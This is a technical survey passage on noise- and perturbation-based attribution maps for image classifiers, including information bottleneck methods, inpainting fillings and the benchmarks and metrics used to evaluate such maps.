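Sliding a patch across the picture fixes the size and shape of the region in advance. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let an optimiser find the region instead. Their mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it. They considered three ways to fill the removed part:

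- a constant colour $\mu_0$, which gives $m\,x + (1-m)\,\mu_0$
- independent Gaussian noise $\eta$, which gives $m\,x + (1-m)\,\eta$
- a blurred copy of the image, with a blur of up to 10 pixels.

The optimiser then looks for the smallest removal that destroys the prediction:

$$\min_m\ \lambda\sum_i (1-m_i) + P_c\big(\text{masked image}\big)$$

The first term increases with every pixel removed, λ sets the weight of that term, and $P_c$ is the probability of the class. The opposite version searches for the smallest part of the image that preserves the prediction on its own.

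The optimiser can also lower the probability of the correct class by adding evidence for another class instead of removing evidence for the correct one. In a picture of a cup, the mask added swirls along the rim. In another picture, it added sharp marks to the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. Fong and Vedaldi found that noise and constant colours cause such artefacts more easily than blur, because they create sharp contrasts. They therefore used blur by default, learned a coarse mask of 28 × 28 cells, penalised jagged masks and shifted the image by a few pixels at random during the search.

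Noise was more useful for checking a finished mask. The masks were simplified into on-or-off regions and applied to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with each of the three fillings. The class probability fell quickly with all three, which suggests that the regions themselves mattered, not just the effect of blurring them. One mask for "chocolate sauce" covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Blotting out the spoon by hand lowered the probability more than blotting out the jar, and the training photographs for that class seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

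### Noise inside the network

The information bottleneck method puts the noise in an intermediate layer. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, measure how much of each position's content the network needs, in bits. If $R$ is the layer's normal output, the network receives

$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_R, \sigma_R^2)$$

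The noise has the same mean and variance as the value it replaces, estimated over many images. At λ = 1 the value passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise is left. Every value in the layer has its own λ, and the method finds them in four steps:

1. Start with every λ at about 0.993, so that the noise has almost no effect.
2. Run the network on ten copies of the image, each with different noise in the layer.
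3. Adjust the λ values to reduce $L_{CE} + \beta L_I$, and repeat for ten rounds. $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the target class a high probability. $L_I$ is the information that passes, and β sets its price.
4. Add up the information over all channels at each position, and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

A slight blur of the mask during the search prevents a grid pattern, which otherwise appears because later layers skip some positions.

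#### The bound for one value

Computing the information exactly would require the distribution of $Z$ over all images, which has no usable formula. Schulz and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian that has the layer's own mean and variance. For a single value $r$, the information score is then the divergence between two Gaussians:

$$-\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2-1}{2} + \frac{\lambda^2(r-\mu_R)^2}{2\sigma_R^2}$$

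This is in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.

| Share of the signal kept (λ) | Bits when the value is average | Bits when it is two standard deviations from average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |

The map therefore depends on both how unusual a value is and how much noise it tolerates. Sarpong and Commey describe the learned noise scale as the attribution, but that description omits the formula's last term.

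Averaged over images, the score never underestimates the true information. Its error equals the divergence between the real distribution of $Z$ and the Gaussian that approximates it, and a divergence is never negative. The score is exactly zero only at λ = 0, when noise has completely replaced the value. If the probability of the target class is still high, the network can predict that class without the value.

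Schulz and colleagues point out that, despite this guarantee, the network may still use the discarded information when no noise is added. For example, if a photograph contains two dogs, the optimiser can discard one and keep the other. The guarantee also applies to positions in the layer rather than to pixels. Neighbouring positions respond to overlapping patches of the image, so information from pixels under a zero-scoring position may still reach the output through the position next to it.

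The noise can also improve the prediction. At the recommended β, fitting a mask to each image raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.0 to 98.4 per cent. The optimiser was given the correct label and learned to suppress evidence for other classes. When the network misclassifies an image, the map can therefore show evidence for the correct class that did not determine the network's original prediction.

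#### Localisation results

Schulz and colleagues tested localisation on 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which a box around the object covered less than a third of the picture. For a box of $n$ pixels, they counted how many of the $n$ highest-scoring pixels fell inside it.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Information bottleneck, masks predicted by a second network | 0.484 | 0.437 |
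| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | not tested | 0.441 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.439 | 0.399 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Covering 14 × 14 patches | 0.341 | 0.358 |
| Random scores | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a guided-backpropagation map by a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. The bottleneck leads by 0.152 on both networks. Smooth, coarse maps tend to do well on tests like this, but covering patches also produces a coarse map and did much worse, so coarseness can't fully explain the results.

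The bottleneck's lead was much smaller when Schulz and colleagues deleted tiles of the image and tracked the prediction. On ResNet-50 with 8 × 8 tiles, the bottleneck scored 0.572 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.565. With 14 × 14 tiles, Guided Grad-CAM led by 0.577 to 0.571. Schulz and colleagues had also tuned their own settings on this test, while the competing methods ran with their authors' suggested settings, so the localisation result is the stronger evidence.

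*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mixture outside image maps. It injects matched Gaussian noise into the components of the language model GPT-2 and keeps those that tolerate the least noise. Unlike earlier methods, it doesn't need a corrupted input designed for each task.

### From the layer back to the pixels

A map from an intermediate layer is blurry, and enlarging it makes sense only if positions in the layer correspond to positions in the image. Moving the noise to an earlier layer would sharpen the map, but the Gaussian stand-in fits early layers badly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) show this with a photograph of a broom in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. As they moved the bottleneck towards the input, it increasingly overestimated the information, and the broom faded from the map.

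Their extension, InputIBA, uses the deep layer to guide a mask on the pixels:

1. Fit the ordinary bottleneck in a deep layer.
2. Find a mask $\lambda_G$ for the input pixels, such that the noisy image produces deep features with the same distribution as those the deep bottleneck lets through. A generator proposes noisy images, and a second network learns to tell their features from the target ones.
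3. Fit a final pixel mask Λ with the original objective, but measure its information relative to $\lambda_G$.

For one pixel value $I$ with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the information in step 3 is

$$\ln\frac{1-\lambda_G\Lambda}{1-\Lambda} + \frac{(1-\Lambda)^2}{2(1-\lambda_G\Lambda)^2} + \frac{(I-\mu)^2(\Lambda-\lambda_G\Lambda)^2}{2(1-\lambda_G\Lambda)^2\sigma^2} - \frac12$$

If $\lambda_G = 0$, this is the earlier formula. If $\lambda_G = 1$, it is zero for any Λ below 1, so keeping the pixel adds no penalty. Pixels that the deep layer weights highly can therefore be kept with almost no penalty, whether or not the prediction depends on them. This sharpens the map, but zero bits no longer necessarily means that noise has replaced the pixel.

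Zhang and colleagues scored how densely attribution filled the object's bounding box over a range of thresholds, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. InputIBA scored 0.476, the original bottleneck 0.356 and integrated gradients 0.155. Guided backpropagation scored 0.421, but Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that it reconstructs image features instead of explaining the prediction. InputIBA also did best in their ImageNet test of inserting and deleting pixels. InputIBA took 24 seconds to produce one map on a single graphics card.

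### Filling the gap with a plausible background

A photograph with a block of static or grey in it is unlike anything in the training set. The alternative is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with content that suits the surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, compared inpainting with simpler fillings by covering the bird in 1,000 photographs. The Inception-v3 network had classified 92.3 per cent of the originals correctly.

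| Filling | Birds still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

With blur or grey, the network still recognised many of the birds because enough of the bird or its outline remained. Noise lowered accuracy the most, but it may not be the best way to remove a bird, because accuracy can fall either when the evidence is gone or when something new misleads the classifier, and the test cannot separate the two.

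LIME hides regions of the image at random, and the filling it uses can be badly misleading. Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 grey-masked LIME samples made from 200 photographs. The network assigned about 20.5 per cent of them to three of the 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood, a frilly grey mushroom. With inpainting, the predictions spread almost evenly over the classes. The share may differ for ordinary photographs, because the 200 were not a random sample. Inpainting had made LIME much more stable on half of them and less stable on the other half.

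The effect is well supported. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out 16 × 16 patches and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The prediction changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. When they made LIME maps with eight different filling colours, the maps agreed with one another little more than random maps would.

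They also found two remedies that need no generative model. The first is to use a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, so the user can leave patches out instead of filling them in. Its predictions stayed related to the picture when patches were left out. The second is to retrain the network. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing also reduced the problem, but the map then explains the retrained network, not the original one.

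Inpainting made maps more stable but only slightly more accurate at finding objects. With 150 regions, the structural similarity between LIME maps from different random samples rose from 0.163 to 0.371. LIME's localisation error fell from 28.05 to 26.55 per cent, and that of a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's method fell from 24.4 to 24.03 per cent. None of these tests compared inpainting with Gaussian noise.

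*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) compared noise with five other fillings for learning masks on ResNet. Noise, blur and the average colour all tended to leave more stray marks than the three fillings that used the surrounding pixels. Chang and colleagues searched for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, because masks that destroy it produced more artefacts. Agarwal and Nguyen object that this forces the inpainter to invent a whole background from the object alone, and they found feathers and beaks in the backgrounds it generated. Their own masks, which destroy the prediction, had a localisation error of 24.03 per cent, against 27.9 per cent for Chang and colleagues' method. With blur in place of the inpainter, their error was 24.4 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement came from the search rather than the inpainter.

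Inpainting replaces a region with content predicted from its surroundings, so the region gets little credit when those surroundings reveal what was there. In *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021) describe a trade-off between crude fillings, which credit irrelevant pixels, and generative ones, which miss relevant pixels. They propose fillings that fit the data but are as unrelated as possible to the original pixels, and test them on handwritten digits.

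### When clipping does the removing

The noise that a classifier receives may differ from the noise a paper describes if pixel values are clipped after the noise is added. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained small networks under limits on size and running time. To see which parts of an image each network used, they added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 inside a 5 × 5 window, clipped the resulting pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, and recorded the drop in the probability of the correct class as the window slid across the image.

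That range suits ordinary pixel values, but these pixels were normalised, so that 0 stood for the average colour and every darker value was negative. Clipping changed many pixels far more than the noise did:

| Normalised value before | With noise of σ = 0.05 | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (dark) | about −1.55 to −1.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 (fairly bright) | about 0.45 to 0.55 | about 0.45 to 0.55 |
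| 1.8 (very bright) | about 1.75 to 1.85 | 1 |

The dark value moves by 1.5, or thirty times the noise level. Butkus and colleagues explain in an appendix that clipping dominates and the procedure acts as a partial covering of the image. The covering is uneven: a dark patch turns into the average colour, while a fairly bright one barely changes and can get almost no credit even if the network depends on it. Clipping also treats each colour channel separately, so it can shift a pixel's hue.

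Butkus and colleagues used the maps to suggest that heavily constrained networks rely on evidence spread across the image, while less constrained ones focus on parts such as a dog's face. The comparison still has some value because all the networks received the same kind of disturbance, but the maps measure sensitivity to losing dark and very bright pixels more than sensitivity to noise. Printing the pixel values just before they enter the network would reveal such a mismatch.

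### Removing a feature or adding texture

Replacing a region with noise removes broad shapes and shading, but gives detectors of fine detail a strong new signal. For example, it adds texture to smooth sky. When independent noise with standard deviation σ is averaged over a 16 × 16 area, the result has a standard deviation of only σ/16, which is close to a flat colour. A detector that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour instead gets a difference with a standard deviation of about 1.4σ.

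Adding noise on top of the image removes features even less reliably. Suppose a patch of 256 pixels is darker than its surroundings by 0.2, and the user adds noise with σ = 0.2. At each pixel the noise is as strong as the patch's contrast, but after averaging over the patch, the contrast is 16 times stronger than the remaining noise. The noise will therefore hardly affect a network that relies on the broad shape, though it may hide the feature from one that relies on fine fur.

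The information bottleneck method matches its noise to a layer's mean and variance. This keeps each value within its usual range but can produce unusual combinations of values, since neighbouring values normally vary together. Mixing the original values with noise also reduces their variance, by half at λ = 0.5. The network may respond to these changes as well as to the missing information.

To test whether the noise itself lowers the class score, the user can fill the same region with a flat patch of the noise's average colour. If both fillings lower the score by about the same amount, the loss of the original content is the more likely cause. If only the noise lowers it, the added texture is more likely. Both patches have visible edges, which may also affect the score, so the user should also place each patch on a part of the background that shouldn't matter. Agarwal and Nguyen found that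 even when a grey patch lay outside the object's box, it changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted patch.

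## Testing whether noise-based maps find the right features

A map can outline an object perfectly and still misidentify the features the classifier uses. In the altered handwritten digits from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the brightness of the top left corner indicates the correct label. A network trained on these images classifies more than 99 per cent of them correctly, and removing the corner from the test images confirms that the network relies on it.

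The article compares two maps for this network. An edge detector followed by a blur traces the digit neatly without using the network. Expected gradients, with training images as baselines, highlights the corner. The corner map is correct, but anyone choosing by eye would probably pick the edge detector's map, because people recognise digits by their strokes. The original tests of SmoothGrad relied on the same kind of visual judgement. Numerical tests avoid it, but each depends on its own assumption.

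### What the tests measure

| Test | Procedure | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Check whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object | More hits |
| Mask overlap | Count how many of the top-scoring pixels lie inside the object's outline or box | Larger share |
| Deletion | Replace pixels with a filling, highest scores first, and track the class probability | Faster fall |
| Insertion | Start from the filling alone and restore pixels, highest scores first | Faster rise |
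| Class sensitivity | Explain two different classes for one image and compare the maps | Less similar maps |
| Retraining | Remove the top-scoring pixels from the training and test images, then train a new network | Greater loss of accuracy |
| Weight randomisation | Replace trained weights with random ones and compare the maps | Less similar maps |
| Infidelity | Disturb the image and compare the change in class score with the change that the map predicts | Smaller error |

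The pointing game and mask overlap measure how well a map locates the object in an image. They are valid only if the classifier uses the object, so the correct map of the altered digits would fail both.

Deletion and insertion measure faithfulness. Researchers usually report the area under the curve, which is the average class probability over the procedure. A low area is good for deletion and a high one is good for insertion. Both scores depend only on how the attributions rank the pixels, so multiplying every attribution by ten would not change them.

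### The Expected Gaussian IG benchmark

The largest test of Gaussian noise baselines comes from Kavak and Wachinger, whose method averages integrated gradients over independent noise images. They compared 15 attribution methods on three sets of photographs:

- 1,000 from ImageNet, one per class
- 1,480 of cats and dogs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, 40 for each of 37 breeds
- 1,020 from the Flowers-102 dataset, 10 for each of 102 species.

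Kavak and Wachinger ran each set through two networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer PVT-v2-B2, for six settings in total. They used only photographs that the network classified correctly, and they explained the score of the correct class. For deletion and insertion, they replaced pixels with the average colour of the training images.

The evaluation used nine measures. Besides deletion and insertion, three correlations test whether the sizes of the attributions match the effects of the colour values on the prediction. The faithfulness correlation, for example, replaces a random 5 per cent of the colour values and compares the sum of their attributions with the fall in the prediction, repeating this 100 times. The other two correlations make a similar comparison using groups of values sorted by attribution. Three localisation measures apply only to the ImageNet and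 pet photographs, because the flower photographs have no masks. Class sensitivity is the structural similarity between the map for the correct class and the map for a random other class, where 1 means identical.

The table gives averages over the settings for five of the measures.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher) | Faithfulness correlation (higher) | Pointing game (higher) | Similarity across classes (lower) |
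|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, absolute | 0.2801 | 0.3457 | 0.0061 | 0.6696 | 0.5615 |
| Plain gradient, signed | 0.2535 | 0.2443 | −0.0082 | 0.6781 | 0.4835 |
| Gradient times image | 0.1989 | 0.2926 | 0.0673 | 0.6900 | 0.6196 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.2636 | 0.2769 | 0.0244 | 0.7088 | 0.6116 |
| Expected gradients, training-image baselines | 0.1744 | 0.3722 | 0.0558 | 0.7736 | 0.4775 |
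| Guided IG (changes pixels with small gradients first) | 0.2266 | 0.2613 | 0.0621 | 0.8197 | 0.6119 |
| Blur IG (sharpens the image from a blur) | 0.2028 | 0.3022 | 0.0198 | 0.8404 | 0.5300 |
| Path from the PixelDiT generator | 0.1364 | 0.3351 | 0.0740 | 0.7917 | 0.5849 |
| Path from the diffusion generator | 0.1555 | 0.3203 | 0.0291 | 0.7531 | 0.6133 |
| 1 Gaussian baseline | 0.1269 | 0.3474 | 0.0735 | 0.8057 | 0.5268 |
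| 1 Gaussian baseline, 16 random paths | 0.0989 | 0.4174 | 0.0781 | 0.8427 | 0.5452 |
| 16 Gaussian baselines | 0.0901 | 0.4578 | 0.2070 | 0.8513 | 0.4000 |

Averaging over 16 Gaussian baselines gave the best result in every column. It was also best on two of the four remaining measures and second on the other two, behind the gradient times the image on one correlation and Guided IG on one measure of mask overlap.

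The results for individual settings are more mixed. The 16 baselines won on deletion in all six settings, but on insertion in only four. In the other two, both with ResNet-50, the absolute value of the plain gradient did better (0.396 against 0.299 on the pets and 0.221 against 0.155 on the flowers). In the pointing game, the 16 baselines had the highest average but didn't come first in any of the four settings, because a different method won in all or nearly all of them. Even the best faithfulness correlation was only 0.207, so the sum of the attributions of a random set of pixels predicted little about what happened when those pixels were replaced.

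#### A high pointing score from maps that ignore the class

Deconvolution passes the class score backwards through the network and keeps only positive signals at each layer. On ResNet-50, it scored 0.785 in the pointing game, slightly above the 0.769 that integrated gradients with a black baseline scored on the same photographs. But its maps for two different classes had a similarity of 0.9999, so they cannot explain why the network chose one class over another, such as beagle over teapot.

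Guided Grad-CAM is a milder case. It scored 0.909 in the pointing game, compared with 0.883 for the 16 Gaussian baselines on the same ResNet-50 photographs, but its similarity across classes was 0.860. Kavak and Wachinger reasonably left methods they ran only on ResNet-50 out of their ranking, so "best in the pointing game" applies only to the other methods.

A detector of edges and foreground objects can therefore easily achieve good localisation. The evidence for Gaussian baselines is stronger because they combine good localisation with the lowest similarity across classes.

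#### How fair is the comparison?

The most obvious problem is the extra computation, because sixteen baselines with 100 steps each take about 16 times as many gradients as one path. The single Gaussian baseline needs only one path and achieves 79 per cent of the sixteen baselines' gain over the black baseline on deletion, 68 per cent in the pointing game and only 39 per cent on insertion.

With the ordinary number of gradients, Gaussian noise was also not the best on every measure. Training-image baselines beat the single Gaussian baseline on insertion, 0.3722 to 0.3474, and scored higher in five of the six settings. They also had lower similarity across classes. Kavak and Wachinger didn't test training-image baselines with the larger number of gradients, 1,600, so we can't tell from the benchmark which kind of baseline is better when both use many samples.

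Filling pixels with the average ImageNet colour may favour Gaussian noise too. On the scale from −1 to 1, that colour is about −0.03 in red, −0.09 in green and −0.19 in blue, while the average of the clipped noise is 0. In a linear classifier, replacing pixel $i$ with a colour $m$ lowers the class score by $w_i(x_i - m)$. Independent noise baselines give the pixel an average attribution of $w_ix_i$, which is almost the same when $m$ is close to zero. A black baseline gives $w_i(x_i + 1)$, which can rank the pixels quite differently. This is an inference from the linear case. Kavak and Wachinger said they used the average colour to avoid favouring the black baseline.

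Two of their results suggest that the filling is only part of the explanation. Gaussian noise did well on the pointing game and the comparison across classes, neither of which involves filling. Training images also average out close to the filling colour, yet their deletion score was 0.1744, clearly worse than the single Gaussian baseline's 0.1269. Repeating the deletion test with a black filling would measure the filling's effect directly.

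#### Controls against generative paths

The benchmark also includes controls that separate the effect of a generator's noise image from the effect of its curved path. Simple noise won more comparisons than it lost, but many of the average differences were small.

| Baseline and path | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDiT: own noise image, generator's path | 0.1364 | 0.3351 | 0.7917 |
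| PixelDiT: own noise image, straight line | 0.1370 | 0.3328 | 0.7944 |
| PixelDiT: another photograph's noise image, straight line | 0.1253 | 0.3415 | 0.7956 |
| Diffusion: own noise image, generator's path | 0.1555 | 0.3203 | 0.7531 |
| Diffusion: own noise image, straight line | 0.1367 | 0.3335 | 0.7563 |
| Diffusion: another photograph's noise image, straight line | 0.1265 | 0.3424 | 0.7763 |
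| Fresh Gaussian noise, straight line | 0.1269 | 0.3474 | 0.8057 |

With PixelDiT, straightening the path changed the deletion score by less than 0.001. Swapping the noise images between photographs improved the deletion score in all 12 combinations of dataset, network and generator. One possible reason, which Kavak and Wachinger didn't test, is that a noise image recovered from a photograph keeps traces of it. Where the two images have similar values, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ shrinks and the pixel gets less credit.

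### Results by network, and SmoothGrad's scores

In Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark, Gaussian noise improved localisation for both networks. Compared with a black baseline, one Gaussian baseline raised the pointing score on ImageNet from 0.773 to 0.903 for ResNet-50 and from 0.643 to 0.714 for PVT-v2-B2. On the pets, the score rose from 0.766 to 0.848 for ResNet-50 and from 0.654 to 0.758 for PVT-v2-B2. Two networks are too few to show that noise suits every network, so it is safest to test it on the network being explained, with the attribution method that will be used.

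Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark does not include SmoothGrad, but Myana and colleagues compared it with five other methods on six networks, using 10 per cent noise and 50 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score on every network. On ResNet101 it scored 0.183, compared with 0.395 for integrated gradients with a black baseline, and on ViT-Base it scored 0.367, compared with 0.535. It did slightly better on deletion, ranking second to last on five networks and last on one.

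A gradient gives the effect of a small change in a pixel, whereas insertion replaces the filling with the pixel's full value, so these scores do not show that SmoothGrad computes the wrong gradient. The treatment of signs can matter as much. In Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark, taking the absolute value of the plain gradient raised its insertion score from 0.244 to 0.346 but made its deletion score slightly worse.

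### How the filling can reverse a ranking

Deletion depends strongly on what fills the deleted pixels, as a linear classifier with three pixels shows. Its score is $-2x_A + x_B + 3x_C$, with pixel values from −1 (black) to 1 (white). If A is black, B is white and C is mid-grey (0), the score is 3. Integrated gradients gives A, B and C attributions of 2, 1 and 0 with a mid-grey baseline, and 0, 2 and 3 with a black baseline.

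Deleting the pixels in each order, with each filling, gives these areas under the curve of the class score:

| Order of deletion | Mid-grey filling | Black filling |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (ranking from the mid-grey baseline) | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| C, B, A (ranking from the black baseline) | 2.17 | −0.50 |

Lower scores are better, so each ranking scores better than the other when removed pixels are filled with its own baseline. Both maps are exact, but they measure the effects of different ways of removing a pixel.

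In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version for linear classifiers. If deleted pixels are set to zero, integrated gradients, the gradient times the image, RISE and covering pixels one by one get the best deletion scores. If the test instead adds uniform noise between 0 and 1, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best. This noise has a mean of 0.5, so adding it to pixel $i$ changes the classifier's score by $0.5w_i$ on average, whatever the pixel's colour.

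The printed formula for the noise has a sign problem. Adding the noise to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, so starting with the most negative weights would lower it fastest. The result holds as stated if the noise is subtracted. With Gaussian noise of mean zero, the average change is zero and every order does equally well. The point about fillings holds in each case.

Real networks show the same dependence. Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried 11 fillings, including Gaussian and uniform noise, constant colours, shuffled pixels and versions of the image that kept some of its spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the filling.

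The ranking on insertion was much steadier, but this was because the score came mostly from unrealistic images. Insertion starts from an image made only of filling, which is unlike anything the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues measured each image's distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal features, and found that about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from steps where the image was far from the training data. A method can therefore do well by first restoring the pixels that make the picture look normal soonest, even if they contribute little to the class in the intact photograph.

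Few fillings are neutral for the network either. When an image consisted entirely of filling, the network usually still confidently predicted a class. Fillings that removed more evidence also moved the image further from the training data. Picard and colleagues propose optimising a separate filling for each network so that the network's last internal layer outputs zeros. This improved the trade-off, but using a different filling for each network makes scores harder to compare between networks.

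Deletion scores are therefore most useful when a ranking holds under several fillings, including at least one that differs from every baseline in the comparison.

### Infidelity and the choice of disturbance

Deletion checks only the order of the pixels. Infidelity also checks the sizes and signs of their attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for a map $\Phi$ and a random disturbance $I$, which they subtract from the image:

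$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\Phi - \big(f(x) - f(x-I)\big)\big)^2\Big]$$

The product $I\cdot\Phi$ is the map's predicted fall in the class score, and $f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the actual fall. Here each entry of the map is the effect on the score per unit of change in a pixel, like a gradient.

The best map depends on the disturbance $I$. Yeh and colleagues show that if $I$ changes one pixel at a time by a vanishingly small amount, the plain gradient is best. If $I$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero, minimising the error is the same linear regression that estimates attributions from outputs alone, and the best map is the gradient of the smoothed model. SmoothGrad with enough copies and the same noise level as the test therefore scores best on this version by construction.

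Yeh and colleagues mostly tested other disturbances, and smoothing helped more when the disturbance included noise. For handwritten digits, they used the difference between the image and a noisy baseline (a fixed reference image plus Gaussian noise). SmoothGrad lowered the plain gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84, while a map optimised for this disturbance reached 0.51. For ImageNet photographs, where they removed square patches, SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24.

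A small experiment with 16 people tested whether infidelity measures anything useful. Each image had a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied on the picture and another on the caption, and the participants had to tell which was which from the attribution maps alone. With the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, they were right 47 to 53 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. With a map that minimised infidelity when either half was removed, they were right 88 per cent of the time.

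That map had an advantage, because its disturbance already divided the image into the two possible answers. The result for SmoothGrad is still disappointing, because its cleaner-looking maps did not help people answer a simple question about which half of the image mattered.

### Retraining and randomised weights

When deleting pixels lowers a network's confidence, the cause may be the missing pixels or the strange appearance of the altered image. The retraining test is meant to separate the two. Researchers replace the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with filler, then train a new network on the altered training images. Because the new network has been trained on images with the same filler, a fall in its accuracy suggests that the missing pixels carried information about the class.

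Hooker and colleagues introduced the test in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). On several photograph datasets, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did better than removing pixels at random, but ordinary SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and integrated gradients did not. These results helped make the squared and variance versions popular.

Retraining tests do not settle which version describes a given network best, because the new network may use different features from the old one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of two features that carry nearly the same information. If the original network uses only one of them, a correct map highlights only that one. When that feature is removed, the new network learns from the other and stays accurate, so the correct map scores poorly. VarGrad can score well even when it misdescribes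 the original network. It assigns no importance to a feature whose effect on the network's output is perfectly steady, however large, but it can still find areas that are informative for a new network. The new network may also recognize the class from the shape of the removed area, which would keep accuracy high after a neatly outlined object is removed.

A more basic test, weight randomisation, checks whether the map depends on what the network has learned. Yeh and colleagues replaced the last layer of a trained ResNet-50 with random weights and compared the maps before and after. For signed maps, the rank correlations were only 0.10 to 0.18, so the maps had changed a great deal. The correlations were about 0.6 for the absolute versions of the plain gradient and integrated gradients, with or without SmoothGrad.

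Noise therefore had little effect on the maps in this test, whereas discarding the sign had a large one. This is probably because all the earlier layers kept their trained weights and still respond strongly to edges and textures, so the gradients remain large in the same places even when their signs become arbitrary.

A correct map can also fail this test. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* includes another altered set of digits, in which the brightness of noise scattered across each image encodes the label. Expected-gradients maps looked alike for a network with random weights and a trained network that was over 99 per cent accurate. The trained network's map was scattered because the evidence was scattered. The example is contrived, but it shows that similar maps do not prove a fault, although they are a reason to investigate.

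### Images with known features

If researchers build the images themselves, they can compare a map with the features that determine the label. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) pasted circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so only the pasted shape could predict the class. The networks classified about 99 per cent of the test images correctly.

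They used these images to evaluate the metrics themselves. For ten attribution methods on four networks, they measured how well each metric's scores agreed with the similarity between the map and the true shape. Average Drop, a common metric, agreed least. It multiplies the image by the map and measures how much the class probability falls, so a map that scores every pixel 1 leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect result. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a map that scored almost every pixel 0.5 did about as well as real methods.

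A metric called ROAD was better at detecting such trivial maps. It deletes the pixels a map ranks as most relevant in one run and those ranked least relevant in another, then compares the effects. It also blends each gap into its surroundings instead of filling it with a flat colour. The trivial maps scored poorly because their ranking of pixels carries no information.

#### Networks with weights set by hand

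A trained network doesn't necessarily use all the features that determine the label. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects at both the centre and the edge. It reached 100 per cent accuracy while using only the objects at the edge. A map that ignored the central objects would have described this network correctly, but it would have been scored as wrong in a test that expected it to highlight both.

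They solved this by setting the weights of a network by hand. The main version has 17 layers and decides which of several colours covers the most pixels. Its detectors recognise exact colours and its later layers count the pixels of each, so every coloured pixel contributes equally. Optional extra channels respond unpredictably to any colour outside the dataset, which imitates how trained networks behave on unfamiliar images.

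Integrated gradients passed the test when the baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20) on the 0-to-255 scale, but failed with a black baseline, only 20 levels darker. With the correct baseline, background pixels do not change along the path, so they get no attribution. With the black baseline, they pass through colours outside the network's expected inputs, which activate the extra channels. The information bottleneck, which adds noise inside the network, did best among three methods designed to find only positive evidence.

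Adding noise to the input would be a poor way to explain this network. Each colour detector responds only if all three colour values are within one level of the target. With noise of 10 per cent of the pixel range, fewer than 1 in 30,000 pixels would stay that close. Trained networks tolerate noise far better, so a failure here would be little evidence of how SmoothGrad performs on photographs.

Zhang and colleagues used the same networks to check deletion and insertion directly. They ranked attribution methods with each metric and compared each ranking with the one from the known answers. They also tested Sensitivity-N, which works much like the faithfulness correlation.

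| Metric | Rank correlation when unfamiliar colours disturb the network | Rank correlation when they have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

When unfamiliar colours disturbed the network, insertion was nearly useless for choosing a method. This agrees with Picard and colleagues' finding that insertion scores come mostly from unfamiliar images. It also weakens any argument for Gaussian baselines that relies on insertion alone. Deletion was more reliable, though the networks tested were small and artificial.

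#### Pixels that cancel background noise

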